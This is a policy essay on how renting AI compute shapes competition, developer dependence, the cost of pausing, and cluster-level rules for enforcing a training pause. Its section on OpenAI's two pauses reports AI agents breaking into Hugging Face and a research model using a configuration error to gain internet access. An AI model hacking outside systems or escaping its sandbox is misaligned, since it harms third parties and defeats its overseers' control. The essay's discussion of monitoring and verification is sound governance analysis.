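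The second premise is strong for Anthropic, which told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. Chips that only serve customers can also speed up development later, because customers' payments help fund the next model. The total amount of development work also leaves out which developer is ahead. If Claude is better than Grok, moving chips from SpaceX to Anthropic could bring forward the next leading model even if that total stays the same.

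### Does the rent pay for more clusters?

SpaceX's AI division spent $16.4 billion on new equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). The division's revenue, most of it rent, was less than half that amount.

Anthropic's rent will soon cover more of the division's spending on building. Once all the leased capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay about $9.3 billion a quarter, equal to 57 per cent of what the division spent on building in the third quarter. SpaceX expects its spending to stay near the third-quarter level. Some of the new capacity will presumably train Grok, so Anthropic's rent could help a competitor.

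But SpaceX was building quickly before it had large tenants. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September. It had reached roughly 1 gigawatt before Anthropic signed its first lease in May, so rent can't explain the earlier growth, though it may explain why SpaceX has kept building quickly.

The link between leases and construction is stronger for neoclouds, which often borrow against a tenant's promise to pay. Without a tenant, they may not be able to build. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for Anthropic's capacity. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building.

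The tenant pays for this growth. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which it said costs significantly more than comparable capacity on long contracts. Its compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving less money for its own projects. If factories are already making as many AI chips as they can, extra spending mostly raises prices and determines who gets the chips. Renting speeds up development most when it brings idle chips into use, or when long contracts persuade chipmakers to expand.

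### More developers, but few owners

If nobody rented out compute, only companies with their own enormous data centres could train the largest models. In the United States, that would probably mean only Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI became leading developers by renting, and Reflection AI is trying to do the same. Compared with a world without renting, then, renting makes AI development less concentrated.

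Renting looks worse when compared with a market of many independent hosts. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, examined three such partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

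In return, the investors received equity in the developers and, in some cases, rights to a share of their revenue. Some also gained a say in the developers' decisions or preferential treatment as their cloud supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC's staff called "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $8 billion and $5 billion comes back as cloud revenue, it has put much less than $8 billion of its own money at risk, and it has gained a customer that other hosts can't easily win.

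The staff identified three risks to competition. Cloud companies might give their partners compute that other developers needed. Contracts and specialised software could make it expensive for a developer to change hosts. And the cloud companies, which build competing models, could see their partners' finances, customer numbers and technical methods.

The report helps explain these contracts, but it doesn't show that they harmed competition. Its private evidence ends in September 2024, and the staff did not find illegal conduct. Two FTC commissioners also dissented in part. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. He became the agency's chairman a few days later.

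The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also examined the Microsoft partnership, and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so there was no merger to investigate. Neither authority's work covers the SpaceX leases, which began more than a year later.

SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, so the concerns about ownership and circular spending don't seem to apply to their deal. Anthropic can also leave SpaceX much sooner than it can leave Google or Amazon. But SpaceX still learns about its rival's plans from Anthropic's orders, and the hundreds of thousands of GPUs it leases to Anthropic aren't available to smaller developers. Reflection's lease costs about a twentieth as much per month as Anthropic's will.

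Circular spending has spread from cloud companies to chip suppliers. AMD has committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and will supply it with capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover lease payments on Broadcom's chips. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then convert the debt into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. If Anthropic's business weakened, one of its main suppliers could gain a larger stake in it.

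Renting has probably increased the number of companies that can develop frontier models. But most of those without their own data centres depend on a small group of suppliers, many of which are also their investors or competitors.

### When the host needs the tenant

"Customer B", reportedly Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. An anonymous source identified Anthropic to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment. Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) notes that the customer paid more than the US government, previously SpaceX's largest customer.

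Anthropic may have been even more dependent on SpaceX. Customer B paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out the match but noted that neither company's filing connects the two amounts. If they refer to the same payments, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's $9.86 billion compute bill. It would have supplied a smaller share of the computing, because short-term capacity costs more.

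This gives both companies a reason to keep the lease going. SpaceX would have to replace a third of its revenue if Anthropic left, and Anthropic would have to turn customers away or cut its research if SpaceX took the machines back. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, but the lease was then less than half its present size, and a tenant able to pay $3.1 billion a month would be much harder to find.

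Anthropic's position relative to SpaceX is likely to strengthen as its other suppliers deliver. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX lease to be the first it gives up. But either company can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027, while $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments may still fall through or end early. Nearly all the spending on those commitments is due after September 2027. Until that capacity arrives, Anthropic probably has more to lose than SpaceX if the lease ends early.

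Suppliers' guarantees spread the dependence further. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying for a group of leased chips. If Anthropic still owed $60 billion and the chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would have to pay $13.5 billion, the difference between the sale price and the 72.5 per cent of the debt it guarantees ($43.5 billion). Fewer companies can use these Google-designed TPUs than Nvidia's GPUs, so the chips could sell for little and the loss could be large.

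### What it costs to leave the chips idle

Take-or-pay contracts make a pause expensive because the developer owes rent even on machines it isn't using. A developer that rents 100,000 H100s at $2.65 an hour each and stops using them for 180 days would still owe about $1.14 billion for that period.

| Terms of the lease | Rent the developer bears |
|---|---|
| Take-or-pay, with no right to sublet | $1.14 billion |
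| Either side can leave on 90 days' notice | $572 million |
| Take-or-pay, but the developer sublets at once for 80 per cent of the rent | $229 million |

Short leases save the developer money only if a pause is long. If it stopped for two weeks, it would owe about $89 million under either of the first two contracts, because the notice period is longer than the pause. If it gave notice to save money on a longer pause, it would have to find another cluster before resuming.

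According to CNA, Anthropic expected in September to spend at least $518 billion on compute, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom total $413.7 billion, which accounts for the whole 80 per cent. Most of the rest was the SpaceX lease, then worth up to $84.5 billion, so the one large supplier Anthropic could leave quickly was a direct competitor.

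IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that the September figures came from an earlier, confidential prospectus and aren't directly comparable with later figures. In the latest version, Anthropic's compute commitments total $895.4 billion. About 24 per cent of that is conditional or can be terminated, and the rest is firm.

If Anthropic stopped training, it could use many of the chips covered by these commitments to serve customers it currently has no room for. It would then lose mainly time, and its revenue might even increase for a few months. A developer that owned its chips would face much the same choice, because it would already have paid for them.

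A long pause would be harder, because if rivals released better models during it, Anthropic could lose customers while its rent stayed the same. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this with the fixed payments Anthropic owes for compute.

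Anthropic's compute contracts would make a pause expensive, but the company could afford one. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News. It expected to pay $69.8 billion towards its compute commitments over the following year. Even with no revenue, it could keep paying at that rate for about two years, before salaries and other costs.

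### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI, which also rents most of its compute, paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the two weeks to improve its security and monitoring, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold afterwards.

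The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the work resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI kept using some of the machines in August for smaller training runs and tests, and it gave safety research priority when moving work to its more secure systems. It reported "great cost and delays" but published no amount, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cost was rent for unused chips.

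Some of the slowdown will last. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. A developer can therefore do less research with the same chips and has to rent more to keep up its old pace.

OpenAI's experience shows that a developer with huge compute commitments can stop important training for two weeks. It is much weaker evidence that such a developer could pause for six months, when customers might leave and new chips would keep arriving. OpenAI was also nearly alone in pausing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up.

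### If a paused developer rents out its chips

Over the following weeks, more developers backed a slowdown. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argued that competitive pressure discourages any company from slowing down on its own. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

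If a pause covered only a company's own training, the company could still rent its chips to a developer that hadn't paused. Suppose five developers each train on 100,000 H100s, and four of them pause. Total training falls by 80 per cent if the four leave their chips idle, but doesn't fall at all if they rent them to the fifth. The fifth developer could then complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days instead of 29, if it could combine all five clusters without losing efficiency. Slow links between the sites would reduce the gain for a single run, but the developer could still run five separate experiments at once.

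If the more cautious developers paused and rented their chips to the least cautious one, the result could be worse than no pause, because that developer would have most of the chips. The paused developers would have a strong incentive to rent to it, since they would still owe money to their own hosts.

When a developer pauses, its leased chips can go to one that hasn't paused, even if the paused developer never sublets them. If Anthropic paused and gave up its lease, SpaceX could rent the machines to somebody else or train Grok on them. Cape Fear Advisors identified both options in its June letter to regulators. A tenant that wants its pause to slow the whole industry would have to keep paying for chips it didn't use. Take-or-pay contracts make pausing more expensive, but they also prevent other developers from using the chips for as long as the tenant leaves them idle.

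The developers could agree not to rent to anyone who hasn't joined the pause, but this could break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that a company that pauses on its own is unlikely to be part of an illegal conspiracy, but an agreement between competitors to pause might count as an unlawful restriction of output. A joint refusal to rent to a particular rival would look even more like an attempt to harm that rival.

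Companies have asked for an exemption from these laws. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request a ruse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could begin work on safety without an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI can adopt its own safeguards without one, but a ban on renting compute to outsiders would be much safer legally if a government imposed it.

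### A rule that stays with the machines

Whether leasing weakens a pause or cap depends on what the rule limits.

| Rule | Effect of leasing |
|---|---|
| Named developers stop training | They can rent their chips to a developer the rule doesn't name |
| Each company may own only so many chips | A company can rent more |
| No model may use more than a set amount of training compute | A tenant can't train a larger model, but it can train more models or finish sooner |
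| No large training on covered machines, whoever uses them | A new tenant gains nothing unless it can find machines outside the rule |

The last rule closes the gap most directly. If a cluster is under a pause, the pause should continue to apply when the owner leases the cluster, a tenant sublets it or a bank repossesses it. The owner could still rent it out for serving customers or for small experiments, which would cover some of its costs.

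The definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would work for this purpose. It covers any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, regardless of who owns or rents them. Chips count as connected if they share a site, have a fast enough link or work together on the same job. This would include almost every commercial lease of AI chips. Sixteen H100s would need about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a pause aimed only at frontier training could use a much higher limit.

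*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a similar system would work. Governments would ban training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centres. They would also track newly made chips, so that developers couldn't avoid the rule by building new clusters. This tracking matters during a long pause because companies like Anthropic have already ordered chips for delivery over many years.

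The operator of each site would then have to account for how all its chips are used. Scher and Thiergart suggest a register of the jobs running there, with enough evidence to show that most of the chip-hours did not go into a large training run. If a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, an unexplained tenth of its chip-hours over that period would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The records would have to continue through every change of tenant, and inspectors still need a reliable way to recognise training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that governments would also have to look for hidden data centres.

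A pause that covered only American developers' own training would leave another gap, because the November 2026 export rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. A paused developer could lease its cluster in Texas to a Chinese competitor. Amodei has warned that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and such a lease would shorten that lead.

A government that imposed such a rule would also have to decide who pays for the idle machines. If tenants still owed the full rent, they would lobby to end the pause early. If the government cancelled the rent, hosts that had borrowed to build their clusters might fail. It could instead let tenants defer part of the rent and extend each lease by the length of the pause. But the chips would lose value as they aged during the pause, and the host and tenant would still have to share that loss.
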